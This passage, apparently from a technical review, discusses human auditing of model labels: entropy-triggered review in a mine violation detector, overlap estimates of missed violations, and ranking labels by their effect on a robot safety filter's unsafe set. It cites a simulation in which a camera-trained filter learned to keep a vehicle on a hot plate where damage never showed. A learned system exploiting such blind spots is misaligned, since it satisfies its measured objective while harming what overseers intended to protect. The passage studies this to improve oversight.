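Wrong answers tended to have higher entropy and were concentrated in conditions such as poor light, glare, distance or people blocking the view. When the entropy is 0.001 or more, a reviewer sees the three most likely answers instead of one. Wu and colleagues report that the single answer resolved 602 clips correctly and that the three-answer review recovered another 247, leaving 13 wrong. But 602 is the total number of correct answers in the test. Either every correct answer had low entropy, which would be a remarkably clean separation, or the 602 includes some clips that went to review.

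Reviewers' corrections also improved the model. In each of four rounds, inspectors added 500 corrected examples, chosen from uncertain predictions and known failures. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.2%, while a model without the new examples stayed at about 69.9%. There was no comparison with 500 randomly chosen examples, so some or all of the gain may come from having more data.

In the mine, people confirm every prediction before recording a violation, so the system never acts on its own labels. During a four-month trial, the system found 89 confirmed violations and routine inspection found 32, with 25 in common. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. If the two found violations independently, the total would be about $89 \times 32 / 25 = 114$. Together they found 96, so both missed about 18. The true number is probably higher if people and the model tend to miss violations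 in the same dark or distant scenes. The same calculation would work for spills if a person and a model labelled the same recordings separately.

For robot labels, high entropy could direct people to half-tilted blocks or partly hidden candy, but it wouldn't flag white candy that the model confidently labels as a clean table. People therefore have to check some confident labels too, though missed failures are much harder to find with such checks than false alarms. If 1% of frames show a failure and the labels have the error rates of the best model in the single-frame test, a person who checks 300 random "failure" labels will find about 268 false alarms, while 300 random "safe" labels will contain only one or two missed failures.

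### Auditing by effect on the unsafe set

Label checks would be more useful if people started with the labels that affect the filter most instead of choosing at random. One way to rank labels is to flip each one, rerun the backup, and count how many other states change between safe and unsafe. This is only a proposal, but the two-lane road example shows how it would work.

Suppose both obstacles at cell 6 are real but the labels include only the one in lane A. Flipping the label of cell 6 in lane B from "safe" to "failure" adds 13 states to the unsafe set, while flipping any other safe label adds only the state it describes. An auditor would therefore check cell 6 in lane B first and find the missing obstacle in one check instead of up to 39. If the labels include a false obstacle in lane B, flipping either obstacle's label removes 13 states, so the auditor would need to check only those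 two labels.

The ranking can miss errors that depend on each other. If both obstacles are missing from the labels, adding either one back makes only its own cell unsafe, so neither error ranks high. Flipping the labels of similar frames as a group would help, and would also suit clustered mistakes better.

Rerunning the backup takes little time on a grid, but a latent filter has to be trained again. Each filter that Tabbara and colleagues built for written rules took three to five days to train on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, testing 100 groups of labels would take about a year on the same processor.

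An audit that takes less work traces the existing filter's decisions back to the labels behind them. For false alarms, an auditor can start in states that the filter classifies as unsafe, run the fallback policy in the world model, and record where the margin first becomes negative. If many runs end at the same kind of frame, a person should check its label. For missed failures, the auditor can start in states that the filter classifies as safe and look at where the policy goes, because training may have led it to a state that looks safe only because of a wrong label.

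Kim and colleagues built a simulation in which this happens, although there the fault lies in the camera's view. A vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. In ordinary camera images, it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where the damage never showed, while one that also had infrared images drove it off in time. The camera-only classifier had an F1 score of 0.914, so it would have been hard to tell from the score alone that the fallback policy would let the vehicle overheat. Running that policy once while measuring the vehicle's temperature would have exposed the problem.

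Tabbara and colleagues did an informal version of this check when choosing training settings. They watched recordings to see whether the filter enforced the stated rule or simply avoided every object or froze the arm, but they didn't use the recordings to correct labels. An audit inside a world model also needs some confirmation on the real robot, because a person who sees only generated images can't spot a spill that the model fails to predict.
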